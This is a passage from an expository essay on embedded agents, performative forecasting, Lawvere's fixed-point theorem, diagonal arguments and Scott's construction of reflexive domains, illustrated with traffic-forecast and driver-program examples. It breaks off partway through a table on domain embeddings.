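# Reflexive domains and agents that model worlds containing them

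## Agents inside the worlds they model

An embedded agent is part of the world it observes, models and acts on. People, robots, firms and running computer programs are all embedded agents. Most mathematical theories of decision-making describe a simpler agent that stands outside its world, takes in observations and sends back actions. Such an agent can have a complete model of its world without modeling itself, whereas an embedded agent's complete model would have to include the agent, the model itself and whatever the agent does based on that model.

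Written as an equation, this requires the space of possible agents to contain every possible way of responding to agents. In ordinary set theory, no such space exists except in trivial cases. In 1969, the logician Dana Scott found spaces that satisfy equations of this kind by admitting only some functions. A reflexive domain is a space of this kind that matches the collection of its own admitted functions. The same year, F. William Lawvere, who worked in category theory (the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them), proved a general theorem about when self-reference makes such a match impossible. Researchers in economics, game theory, physics and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is) have since encountered the same problem.

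### A forecast that moves the traffic

Suppose a navigation service publishes a forecast of congestion on a coastal road and recommends a route. If the forecast is for an empty road, drivers who read it take that road, and the road fills. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic as its example of a self-negating forecast. The service cannot predict the congestion correctly by studying only the road, the weather and the drivers, because its own forecast and recommendation also affect the congestion.

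Let ŷ be the forecast, a number between 0 (empty) and 1 (jammed), and let y be the congestion that follows once drivers have reacted. The function R gives the outcome for each forecast, so y = R(ŷ). Suppose R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 0.2 brings out enough drivers to produce congestion of 0.8. If the service then publishes 0.8 instead, drivers stay away and congestion is 0.5. The only forecast that comes true is 0.6, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A value that a function maps to itself, as R does with 0.6, is called a fixed point.

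Not every R has a forecast that comes true. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast influences what it predicts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever R is continuous. R is continuous in the ordinary sense if one can hold the output as close as one likes to its present value by holding the input close enough to its own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. In a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The graph of R runs from the left edge to the right edge. A pencil tracing it without leaving the square or lifting off the paper has to touch the diagonal, and the point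 where it does so gives a forecast that comes true.

R may not be continuous. If all drivers crowd onto the road when the forecast is below 0.5 and avoid it otherwise, R drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and no forecast comes true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a starker example, in which someone wants to map the final route of a road still under construction, but the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. If there are two possible routes, the function from maps to roads swaps them and has no fixed point, so the map will be wrong however good the mapmaker is.

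### Inside and outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain embeddedness with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her choice is one of the facts about it.

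The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more for those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its policy, the function from what it observes to what it does, is fixed from the start, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI's hypotheses also cannot include AIXI itself, because they cover only what programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI's choices.

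Emmy faces two difficulties in modeling the world, one of which is size. A fully detailed model of her environment would have to include a fully detailed model of herself, which would be as big as she is. The usual Bayesian method starts from a full list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Most of its guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true world has some probability at the outset. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, beliefs can oscillate forever and probabilities can be badly calibrated. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a setting in which being embedded limits an agent whatever its capacity.

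The second difficulty is self-reference. The road map is an example, because the map that is drawn affects the roads it is supposed to describe. More memory would not help the mapmaker. The equation below isolates this difficulty because it sets no limit on an agent's size or intelligence.

### An equation for the space of agents

The ordinary, dualistic way to divide a world uses a table. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The table's entries are numbers that represent how much she likes each outcome.

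| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a world. If the agent is a driver and the environment's states are rain and no rain, the state doesn't depend on what kind of driver she is. A model of an embedded agent has to include the agent among the things it responds to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing environments with "universes", each of which combines the agent's policy with its surroundings. Its agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations.

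To get an equation, let A be the set of possible agents (no longer a set of options) and let E be the set of possible states of everything else. A world is then a pair, one state of the surroundings and one agent, and E × A is the set of all such pairs. Let X be the set of outputs, for instance the two routes. Assume that an agent may respond to any feature of its world, itself included. Its policy is then a function from E × A to X. The collection of all these functions is a function space, written [E × A → X]. Strictly, a function space contains all the *admitted* functions, and one has to state which those are. For now, admit every function. If each agent is to correspond to a policy and each policy to an agent, then

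A ≅ [E × A → X].

The symbol ≅ stands for isomorphism, a reversible match that preserves structure. When the surroundings have only one state, so that an agent responds to nothing except an agent, E drops out:

A ≅ [A → X].

The set A now appears on both sides, so each agent both responds to agents and has agents respond to it. One of the agents it may face is a copy of itself.

Isomorphism is the strictest of three ways to read the match between agents and policies. Let f be the map that takes each agent to its policy. The weakest reading is that f is a surjection, meaning that every conceivable policy for responding to agents is the policy of some agent. Two agents may still share a policy, just as two programs with different code can behave identically.

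A retract requires more than a surjection. There must also be a map s in the other direction that picks, for each policy p, one agent that has it, so that f(s(p)) = p. A then contains an exact copy of the policy space, which f maps back to the policies, and [A → X] is a retract of A. When all functions are admissible, every surjection has such an s, because one can choose an agent for each policy. When only continuous functions are admissible, s must be continuous too, and such an s may not exist. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) therefore treats surjections and retracts as separate conditions.

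Under an isomorphism, f and s undo each other in both orders, and an agent is nothing more than its policy. Merging agents with the same policy does not always turn a surjection into an isomorphism. Garrabrant and colleagues merge duplicate rows in their tables because they treat two options with the same outcomes everywhere as the same option. With embedded agents, however, a third agent might read the code of two agents that behave alike and treat them differently, and merging the two would leave the third without a well-defined policy. An isomorphism therefore excludes any agent that reacts to how another agent works and not just to what it does. A surjection is enough to ensure that a theory leaves out no response to agents.

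### Counting the policies

Three hypothetical navigation programs, P, Q and R, each learn which program is steering the other car and then pick the coast or the highway. One possible population looks like this.

| | Facing P | Facing Q | Facing R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | coast | coast | coast |
| Q | highway | highway | highway |
| R | coast | highway | highway |

A policy fills each of three cells with one of two routes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Three programs can have at most three of these policies, so at least five belong to no program. One of these is "highway against P, coast against Q, coast against R". It reverses what each program does against itself, so it differs from every program's row in at least one cell.

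Suppose a programmer adds a fourth program to fill that gap. Every policy now needs an extra entry for the new program, so the number of policies rises to 16, and 12 of them have no program. With ten programs there are 1,024 policies, and at least 1,014 have no program. Including the surroundings makes the excess larger. If the weather can be wet or dry, the original three programs face six situations, and there are 64 policies. In general, n agents with k outputs have kⁿ policies, and n is at least kⁿ only when k = 1, meaning every agent does the one thing available. Demski and Garrabrant notice the same growth in another setting, where choosing a reaction to every possible observation means searching a much larger space than choosing an action. Here the observations are agents, so adding agents also increases the number of policies that need one.

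The limit also applies to infinite populations, because Georg Cantor proved that the functions from any set to a two-element set outnumber the set's members, even when the set is infinite. Higuchi states the exact limit for ordinary sets with all functions allowed: a table can list every policy among its rows only if it has at least one row and there is exactly one possible output, which leaves an agent no decisions to make.

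The remaining option is to admit fewer functions, for example only the continuous ones. There are more functions from the real numbers to the real numbers than there are real numbers, but only as many continuous functions as real numbers, because a continuous function's values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. Counting therefore no longer rules out a match, although it does not produce one. Requiring continuity does not help with the three programs, because they are separate points with nothing in between, and every function on such a set is continuous. A restriction like this can exclude functions only if the agents have some structure of their own, such as a notion of closeness or, in Scott's construction, an ordering by how much information each element carries.

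Admitting only functions that are continuous in the ordinary sense excludes some simple policies. "Take the highway exactly when the other driver is more likely than not to take the coast" is easy to state, and plenty of real drivers follow something like it, but it jumps at a probability of one half. Part of the success therefore comes from requiring agents for fewer policies.

### Description, completeness and prediction

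Discussions of embedded agents tend to conflate three questions. Can an agent contain a description of itself? Can a space of agents contain every response to agents? Can an agent predict itself correctly?

Some programs can print their own source text. Higuchi gives one in Python that does this without opening the file that holds the source. It stores a template with a gap in it and fills the gap with the template's own text in quotation marks. The same text serves as instructions to follow and as material to copy, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head", but their objection about size applies to a detailed working model and much less to a compact description. They allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still work out the consequences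 only very roughly.

An agent can have a complete description of itself and still predict itself wrongly. For example, a contrarian program could obtain its own source text, compute a prediction of its next choice and then do the opposite. Its prediction would always be wrong, even though its self-description is perfect. The navigation service, by contrast, can reach an accurate forecast without any description of itself. With R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ, it can publish each day's congestion as the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 0.2, congestion on successive days is 0.8, 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6 as the error halves each day.

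Completeness is a property of a whole space of agents. It depends on which functions one admits and which outputs are possible, and it doesn't require any agent in the space to know or predict anything. Simon's argument about elections needs only one response function, so it doesn't require a space of agents.

Correct self-prediction requires a fixed point, which may not exist where R is discontinuous. Randomizing the forecasts partly solves this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who does not know how people will react, and can only publish forecasts and observe the outcomes, can still efficiently find calibrated randomized forecasts, which agree with outcomes on average under a chosen set of tests. This holds however discontinuous the reaction is. For many sets of tests, the error after n observations shrinks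 in proportion to 1/√n.

But a calibrated forecast can be of little use. Suppose the drivers all switch at 0.5, and the service tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to publish 0.49 or 0.51. The road jams on the 0.49 days and stays empty on the 0.51 days. The average forecast and the average congestion are both one half, so a test that responds only gradually to the published number will detect almost no discrepancy, even though every forecast is off by about half the scale. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecast can pass such tests and explain none of the variation in the outcome.

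## Lawvere's theorem of 1969 and what it forbids

When some functions are inadmissible, comparing the number of agents with the number of policies does little to settle whether every admissible policy belongs to an agent. Lawvere's theorem still applies, and its condition concerns only the outputs. If some admissible rule turns every output into a different output, at least one admissible policy belongs to no agent.

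Lawvere published the theorem in 1969 in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*. In the paper's reprint, Lawvere (2006) writes that he wanted to demystify Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal theory cannot define its own notion of truth.

### The proof in ordinary sets

Let A be a set of agents and V the set of outputs (written X in the equation for the space of agents). As before, f maps each agent to its policy, so f(a)(b) is what agent a does when it faces agent b. For ordinary sets, the theorem is as follows.

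If f is a surjection from A onto the set of all functions from A to V, then every function t from V to V has a fixed point.

To prove it, take any t and define a policy p by

p(a) = t(f(a)(a)).

An agent with this policy, on meeting a, works out what a does against a copy of itself and applies t to the answer. Since f is a surjection, some agent x has this policy, so f(x) = p. When x meets itself, the definition gives p(x) = t(f(x)(x)). But f(x)(x) is the same thing as p(x), so

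p(x) = t(p(x)),

and p(x) is a fixed point of t.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, point out that the proof uses two descriptions of p, one from its definition and one from the agent that has it. The proof is constructive, since it identifies the fixed point as whatever x does against itself. Simon's pencil argument, by contrast, proves that a forecast that comes true exists but does not show which forecast it is.

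Ordinary sets almost never satisfy the theorem's hypothesis. If V contains two different outputs u and w, let t send u to w and everything else to u. This t has no fixed point, so f cannot be a surjection. The theorem is therefore mostly useful in its contrapositive form. Given a t with no fixed point, the formula for p yields a policy that no agent has.

Take four navigation programs, K, L, M and N, in the same situation as P, Q and R earlier.

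| | Facing K | Facing L | Facing M | Facing N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | **coast** | highway | coast | coast |
| L | coast | **coast** | highway | highway |
| M | highway | highway | **highway** | coast |
| N | coast | highway | highway | **highway** |

The bold diagonal shows that K and L take the coast against themselves, while M and N take the highway. If t swaps the two routes, the resulting policy is "highway against K and L, coast against M and N". As with P, Q and R, each program differs from this policy in its own bold cell.

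The contradiction requires a t with no fixed point. If t sent both routes to the highway, the highway would be a fixed point, and the same recipe would give "highway against everyone", which could be somebody's row.

The diagonal is convenient but not essential. Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, shows that changing one cell in every row is enough, provided that no two of the cells share a column. Flipping K's response to L, L's to M, M's to N and N's to K gives "highway against K, coast against L, coast against M, highway against N". No program has this policy either, and none of the four cells involves a program facing itself. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference really plays a role in such arguments, but leaves the question open.

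### What the general version needs

Lawvere proved the theorem for categories, which consist of objects (sets, spaces, domains) and admissible maps between them. His first version assumes a cartesian closed category, which roughly means that the admissible maps from A to V form an object of the category. He then observed that finite products are enough. These supply pairs of agents and a one-point object whose maps into A pick out individual agents. One can then replace f with a single admissible map F from pairs of agents to outputs, where F(a, b) is what a does against b. The policy p is computed by copying a to get (a, a), then applying F, then applying t. Each step is an admissible map, and chaining admissible maps gives an admissible map, so p is one of the policies the population has to cover.

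The remaining condition is weak point-surjectivity. For every admissible policy p, there must be an agent x such that F(x, b) = p(b) for every agent b. Approximate agreement is not enough, as an example in the nLab entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* shows. Suppose the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the outputs are the points of a circle. We can assign each agent a policy so that, for any possible policy and any finite set of opponents, some agent approximates that policy as closely as we like against all of them. But rotating the circle by a quarter turn moves every point, so the rotation has no fixed point. This is consistent with the theorem because some policies have no agent that matches them exactly. An approximation may still be enough for an embedded agent that will only ever meet finitely many others.

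Lawvere's proof does not use all the structure of finite products. It needs the map that copies a, taking a to (a, a), but Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, noticed that it never uses the maps that recover a or b from the pair (a, b). Roberts gives an example with countably infinite sets in which a function is admissible only if each output comes from finitely many inputs. Discarding half of a pair breaks this rule, because infinitely many pairs share the other half. But if F is an admissible function from pairs of agents to the natural numbers, then F(a, a) + 1 is still an admissible function of a, and it differs from every row of F.

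*The No Barber Principle* (2026) offers an informal proposition that the standard argument cannot be carried out in a setting that lacks a copying map. This blocks only one proof and does not by itself produce a surjection. It also helps little when the agents are ordinary computer programs, since anyone can copy source text.

### Cantor, Russell, Turing and Gödel

Georg Cantor's theorem is the case with two outputs. A subset of a set A amounts to a function from A to {in, out}, and swapping "in" and "out" has no fixed point, so no function maps A onto the collection of all its subsets. For example, any list S₀, S₁, S₂, … of sets of natural numbers omits the set of all n that are not in Sₙ, because that set differs from each Sₙ in whether it contains n.

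In Russell's paradox, the rows and columns are both sets, and each cell records whether the column's set is a member of the row's set. Swapping each entry on the diagonal picks out the sets that are not members of themselves, and no row matches the result. So no set has exactly those sets as its members, and the paradox comes from assuming that one does. Yanofsky compares this with the village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. People readily accept that no such village exists, he remarks, but find it more disheartening to learn that a collection doesn't form a set. In his view these are limitations rather than paradoxes, and ignoring a limitation leads to a contradiction.

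In the halting problem, the rows are programs, the columns are numbers that code programs, and each cell records whether the row's program eventually stops when given the column's number. Suppose a program called Halt could compute every cell. One could then write a program g that, given n, runs Halt on the pair (n, n), stops if the answer is "runs forever", and runs forever if the answer is "stops". Since g is a program, it has a row, and Halt gets g's diagonal cell wrong whichever answer it gives. A counting argument could not have proved this, because there are no more computable functions than programs.

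The proof of Gödel's theorem applies Lawvere's theorem in the forward direction. The rows and columns are formulas of arithmetic with one blank, such as "… is even". The cell in row H and column B contains the sentence formed by filling H's blank with the code number of B. Two sentences count as the same if the theory proves them equivalent. The function t turns a sentence P into "no number codes a proof of P". This time the policy p has a row, because arithmetic can express the operation of putting a formula's own code number into its blank. Therefore t has a fixed point, a sentence C that the theory proves equivalent to "C has no proof". A consistent theory cannot prove C, and under a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency it cannot refute C either. Replacing "has no proof" with "is not true" gives Tarski's theorem that no formula defines truth, because some sentence would then be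 equivalent to its own untruth.

### A contrarian agent and its forecast

Suppose a forecaster has to tell a driver, before she sets out, whether she will take the coast road. A contrarian driver takes the highway if the forecast is "yes" and the coast road if it is "no". Her reaction swaps the two outputs, as the road builders' did, so neither forecast can come true.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) imagines an intelligence like Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. Even with this knowledge, the intelligence could not reveal a correct prediction to a device built to act against any prediction it receives, and someone could build such a device. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a predictor facing an agent that defies every forecast must either be inaccurate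 or withhold its prediction. They also consider an agent that does as predicted. "Yes" and "no" are then both fixed points, and the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which to announce.

The difficulty disappears if the driver learns the forecast too late to react. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that Alice could put her prediction of Bob in a sealed envelope, or send it to him encrypted and withhold the key until he has acted. No diagonal argument rules this out, because Bob's choice no longer depends on what Alice wrote.

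A forecaster facing one contrarian driver only needs to look at her reaction function. Lawvere's construction becomes useful when the forecaster has to handle a whole population of programs. Suppose a program F forecasts which route any program takes when it meets any other. A programmer can then write a policy p as a program that, on meeting a program a, computes F(a, a), the forecast for a meeting itself, and takes the route not forecast. F must either be wrong about what p does when it meets itself or give no answer.

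*The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026) shows that adding a single instruction can cause this. The paper considers a judge that has to mark exactly those programs that fail at some task. It starts from systems simple enough to have a correct judge, such as one based on arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and adds an instruction that lets a program look up the verdict on itself. One program then succeeds exactly when the judge marks it as a failure. Either verdict on that program is therefore wrong, and if the judge gives no verdict, the program fails without being marked. Sifnaios concludes that a judge can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: its verdicts are definite, they are correct, and it has no more computing power than the programs it judges.

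Sifnaios also considers verdicts given in rounds, where each program responds to the verdict from the previous round. Every round is computable, but the verdict on the contrarian program alternates forever, taking each value in half of the rounds.

### Four ways out

That average of one half suggests allowing probabilities as outputs. If the contrarian driver takes the coast with probability 1 − q after hearing a forecast of q, the forecast q = 1/2 comes true. By Simon's argument, every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem no longer rules out a surjection. This doesn't show that one exists, and whether a space of agents can cover every continuous policy with outputs in [0,1] became a research question in 2017. Probabilistic forecasts are also less definite. A forecast of one half is correct about the contrarian driver but doesn't help anyone who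 wants to know which road she will take.

Probabilities help only because discontinuous reactions are excluded. Any set of two or more outputs has some function without a fixed point, so such functions have to be ruled out, and requiring continuity is one way to do that. Another is to order the outputs and allow only functions that preserve the order. Abramsky and Zvesper, who extend Lawvere's argument to two players with beliefs about each other, note that every such function has a fixed point if the order is a complete lattice, in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Swapping "false" and "true" reverses their order, so it isn't allowed. Scott's spaces, which nLab's *reflexive object* describes, rest on a related restriction. Ruling out these functions also excludes the contrarian agent in its plain yes-or-no form, without showing how to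 predict it.

A third possibility is to allow functions that sometimes give no answer. No computable function U(n, m) that always gives an answer can list all computable functions that always give one, because U(n, n) + 1 would be missing. A universal computer avoids this problem because it runs every program, including those that never stop. The program for U(n, n) + 1 then has some code number k, and on input k it runs forever. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) quotes Gödel, who called it "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal procedure leads nowhere outside the list. In effect, "no answer" is an additional output that adding 1 leaves unchanged. However, no general method can tell in advance which computations will never stop.

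Withholding a forecast avoids the contradiction only if agents can't react to the silence. Yanofsky shows this with a strengthened liar paradox, whose outputs are true, false and meaningless. A map that sends "true" to "false" and the other two to "true" has no fixed point. Similarly, a driver who defies forecasts and takes the coast if none has arrived by noon is treating silence as a third forecast. A deadline like hers also limits how long a forecast can take to compute. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) observes that a machine with a fixed time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit, since simulation takes extra steps, and classes this as an instance of Lawvere's theorem.

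Finally, one can accept a population that doesn't cover every policy. An example is the population of all programs that reach a decision on every input text. Let D be the program that runs its opponent against a copy of that opponent, then does the opposite of what the opponent did. D reaches a decision against every member of this population, but no member has the same policy. D isn't a member, because against a copy of itself it would simulate D against D, which would start another such simulation, and it would never decide. A theory restricted to programs that always decide therefore leaves out D, even though D is a simple program.

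### Programs with their own source code

None of this prevents a program from having a complete description of itself. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved what people now call the second recursion theorem. Let G be any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input y. Then there is a program z that does, on every input y, what G does when given z's own text:

z(y) = G(z, y).

The proof needs only an operation S that fixes a program's first input. If t is a program with two inputs, S(t, u) is the text of a one-input program that runs t with u as the first input. Let e be the program that takes t and y and computes G(S(t, t), y), and let z be S(e, e). On input y, z runs e on e and y, which computes G(S(e, e), y) = G(z, y). Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that Kleene gave the statement and the proof in two lines of a short note. When students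 asked how he had found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with S. Moschovakis's first application is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and prints its own description.

Programs that print their own text, like Higuchi's, are called quines. The same template trick lets a program do anything else with its text, such as measure it. This is a complete Python program:

```
s = 's = {!r}; print(len(s.format(s)))'; print(len(s.format(s)))
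```

Here `{!r}` marks the gap in the template, and `s.format(s)` fills it to produce the program's whole source. The program then counts the characters with `len` and prints 64, its own length.

Now suppose the computer also has a function `predict`, which takes the source of any program and returns True or False as a forecast of what that program will print. Replace `len` with `not predict` in both places:

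```
s = 's = {!r}; print(not predict(s.format(s)))'; print(not predict(s.format(s)))
```

This is the contrarian program described earlier, written out in full. Any answer that `predict` returns is wrong. Keller (2010) uses a machine of this kind in *The Recursion Theorem* to prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program accepts that input. Self-description is compatible with Lawvere's theorem and makes it easy to write a program that defeats a given predictor.

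Most programs make no such attempt, and many are easy to predict from their source. *Fixed Point Discussion*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents quines as a basic reason to think that an agent reasoning about itself makes sense. But an agent that has its own source code, and even predicts its own action correctly, can still make a bad decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and tries to get as much money as possible. The agent and its world have each other's source code through quining. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", and takes the 5 if it finds one with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the 10.

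Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10, because it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Finding such a proof would make the agent take the 5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, another diagonal result, a theory that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.

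## How Scott built a space that matches its own function space, 1969–1982

Lawvere's theorem rules out a space matching its own function space only if some admissible function on the space has no fixed point. In the spaces Dana Scott found in 1969, every admissible function has a fixed point. He was looking for a mathematical model of the untyped lambda calculus, which logicians developed in the late 1920s and the 1930s as a notation for functions.

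### Functions that apply to themselves

The lambda calculus builds terms from variables in two ways. The term λx.M stands for the function that takes x to M, and MN stands for M applied to N. Applying λx.M to N gives M with N in place of x, so (λx.x)N is N. In the untyped lambda calculus, any term can take any term as its argument, including itself. For example, λx.xx takes an argument and applies that argument to itself. Applying λx.xx to λx.xx therefore gives (λx.xx)(λx.xx) again, so the calculation never ends.

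Scott (1980) recounts in *Lambda Calculus* that Alonzo Church published a system of this kind in 1932 as a foundation for logic. Church hoped to escape Russell's paradox by letting the paradoxical terms have no truth value, but Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser proved in 1935 that the system was inconsistent. A smaller calculus that deals only with equations between terms survived, and Church and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936. Scott found little comfort in their proof because it depends heavily on the exact rules for manipulating terms and gives no reason for choosing those rules.

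A model would provide a space D whose elements the terms stand for. Abramsky and Jung (1994), in *Domain Theory*, use λx.xx to show what D has to be like. In xx, the second x is an argument, so it is an element of D. The first x acts on that argument, so it is a function from D to D. Since both are the same x, elements of D must double as functions on D, which leads to the equation

D ≅ [D → D].

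This is the equation for the space of agents, A ≅ [A → X], in the case where the outputs are agents too.

Self-application alone is easy to arrange. Scott's example is the real numbers with x(y) = x + y. Each number then represents a different function, which can be applied to any number, including itself. But very few functions are represented by a number. Even x(x), which equals 2x, isn't, because no fixed a gives a + x = 2x for every x. Extending the set with new numbers until every function is represented wouldn't work either, because every function would then need a fixed point, and the function that adds 1 has none.

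### Ordering elements by information

Scott solved the problem by ordering the elements and admitting only functions that respect the order. He announced this approach in *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (Scott, 1970), where each data type has a relation similar to approximation.

A driver's log records the route taken on successive days, with c for the coast and h for the highway. A log may be finite or infinite. We say x is below y, written x ⊑ y, if y contains all the information in x. For logs, this means that y is x or a continuation of x. So ch ⊑ chh, but neither c nor h is below the other. The empty log is below every log. Such an element is called bottom, written ⊥, and represents no information. For a computation, ⊥ means that it has not produced an answer and may never produce one.

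A set of elements is directed if it is not empty and, for any two of its members, some member contains the information in both. The logs c, cc, ccc and so on form a directed set. The logs c and h don't, because a log that begins with c can't also begin with h. The limit of a directed set is its least upper bound, the element that contains all the information in the members and nothing more. For c, cc, ccc, … the limit is the infinite log of coast days.

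A domain is an ordered set that has a bottom and a limit for every directed set. The logs form one. So does the set {⊥, true, false}, where true and false are both above ⊥ and neither is above the other. The natural numbers in their usual order do not, because the sequence 0, 1, 2, … has no upper bound. Adding an element ∞ above them all makes them a domain. Scott's earliest domains were lattices, which also have a greatest element, ⊤, that combines even conflicting information.

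A function f between domains is Scott-continuous if it satisfies two conditions:

- If x ⊑ y, then f(x) ⊑ f(y).
- If x is the limit of a directed set, then f(x) is the limit of the values of f on that set.

The function that swaps c and h throughout a log is Scott-continuous. Each new day in the input adds a day to the output and leaves the earlier output unchanged. A function that returns h for the empty log and c for any other log breaks the first condition, because adding a day to the empty log would change the output from h to c. Grodin (2023), in *Recursive Types via Domain Theory*, compares this with the halting problem. A function that returned one answer for ⊥ and another for everything else would detect computations that never finish, and it could not preserve the order.

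The second condition excludes functions that return a result only after reading infinitely much input. Suppose f returns "yes" for the infinite log of coast days and ⊥ for every other log. It would have to read the whole log before returning "yes", because any finite run of coast days could be followed by a highway day. f preserves the order, but it returns ⊥ for each of c, cc, ccc, …, so the limit of its values is ⊥, whereas its value at the limit of these logs is "yes".

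In general, Scott-continuity expresses the idea that each finite part of the output depends on a finite part of the input. An infinite log x is the limit of its finite beginnings, so f(x) is the limit of the values of f on those beginnings. If f(x) starts with chh, then some finite beginning of x must already produce chh, since a limit contains nothing beyond what its approximations contain. For functions on sets, Scott writes the condition as

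f(X) = the union of f(E) over all finite subsets E of X.

Logical consequence has this property because a proof uses only finitely many premises. Alfred Tarski made the property an axiom about consequence in a paper he wrote in 1928.

Continuity is much easier to check than computability, but a continuous function may not be computable. For example, no program computes the function that takes the code number of a program and returns "true" if the program halts and "false" if it doesn't. Yet this function is Scott-continuous if the code numbers form a flat domain, with ⊥ below them and no other order, and the function sends ⊥ to ⊥. Abramsky and Jung describe continuity as a "qualitative approximation to computability". A space that covers every continuous policy will generally include policies that no machine could carry out.

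### From two elements to ten

*Continuous Lattices* (Scott, 1971) gives the full construction, which can start from the smallest domain with more than one element, D₀ = {⊥, ⊤}. These elements can represent the state of a lamp, with ⊥ for "not lit so far" and ⊤ for "lit". An element of the next stage, D₁, is a Scott-continuous function from D₀ to D₀, in effect a device that controls one lamp based on the state of another.

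There are four functions from a two-element set to itself, and three of them preserve the order:

- N (never) returns ⊥ for both inputs.
- E (echo) returns its input.
- A (always) returns ⊤ for both inputs.

The fourth function would light its lamp exactly when the other lamp stays dark. It sends ⊥ to ⊤ and ⊤ to ⊥, which reverses the order, so it is not continuous. Any function that preserves the order is continuous here, because a finite directed set contains its own limit.

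One function is below another if it gives no more information on any input, so N ⊑ E ⊑ A. The next stage, D₂, consists of the continuous functions from D₁ to D₁. NEA denotes the function that returns N, E and A on the inputs N, E and A respectively. Ten of the 27 functions on three elements preserve the order, meaning that their outputs never go down from left to right: NNN, NNE, NNA, NEE, NEA, NAA, EEE, EEA, EAA and AAA.

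The stage after that has 120,549 elements, according to *Order of the domain D_n (n >= 0) in the inverse limit* (Awbrey, 2005), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. These continuous functions are a tiny fraction of the ten billion functions from a ten-element set to itself. Allowing every function would give stages of 2, 4, 256 and 256²⁵⁶ elements, the last a number with 617 digits. Continuity slows the growth, but each finite stage is still smaller than the next, so a match can appear only in the limit.

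### Embeddings and projections

To take a limit, one has to place each stage inside the next. An embedding e from a domain D to a domain D′ comes with a projection p from D′ back to D, both continuous, such that

p(e(x)) = x and e(p(y)) ⊑ y.

Embedding an element and projecting it back recovers it exactly. Projecting an element and embedding the result may lose information but never adds any.

To embed D₀ in D₁, Scott maps each element x to the constant function with value x, so ⊥ becomes N and ⊤ becomes A. The projection sends a function f to f(⊥). Projecting the constant function with value x gives back x, so the first condition holds. The second holds because f(⊥) ⊑ f(y) for every y. The projection sends E to ⊥, since an echo that receives nothing produces nothing.

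Each later embedding and projection comes from the previous pair. If eₙ embeds Dₙ in Dₙ₊₁ and pₙ is its projection, then

eₙ₊₁(f) = eₙ ∘ f ∘ pₙ and pₙ₊₁(g) = pₙ ∘ g ∘ eₙ,

where the right-most function acts first. To apply f to an input that is too detailed for it, one projects the input down a stage, applies f, and embeds the result. For example, E becomes NNA in D₂. The inputs N and E both project to ⊥, which E returns unchanged and the embedding turns into N, while A projects to ⊤ and comes back as A. The ten elements of D₂ project to D₁ as follows.

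| Element of D₁ | Elements of D₂ that project to it | Its embedding in D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| N | NNN, NNE, NEE, EEE | NNN |
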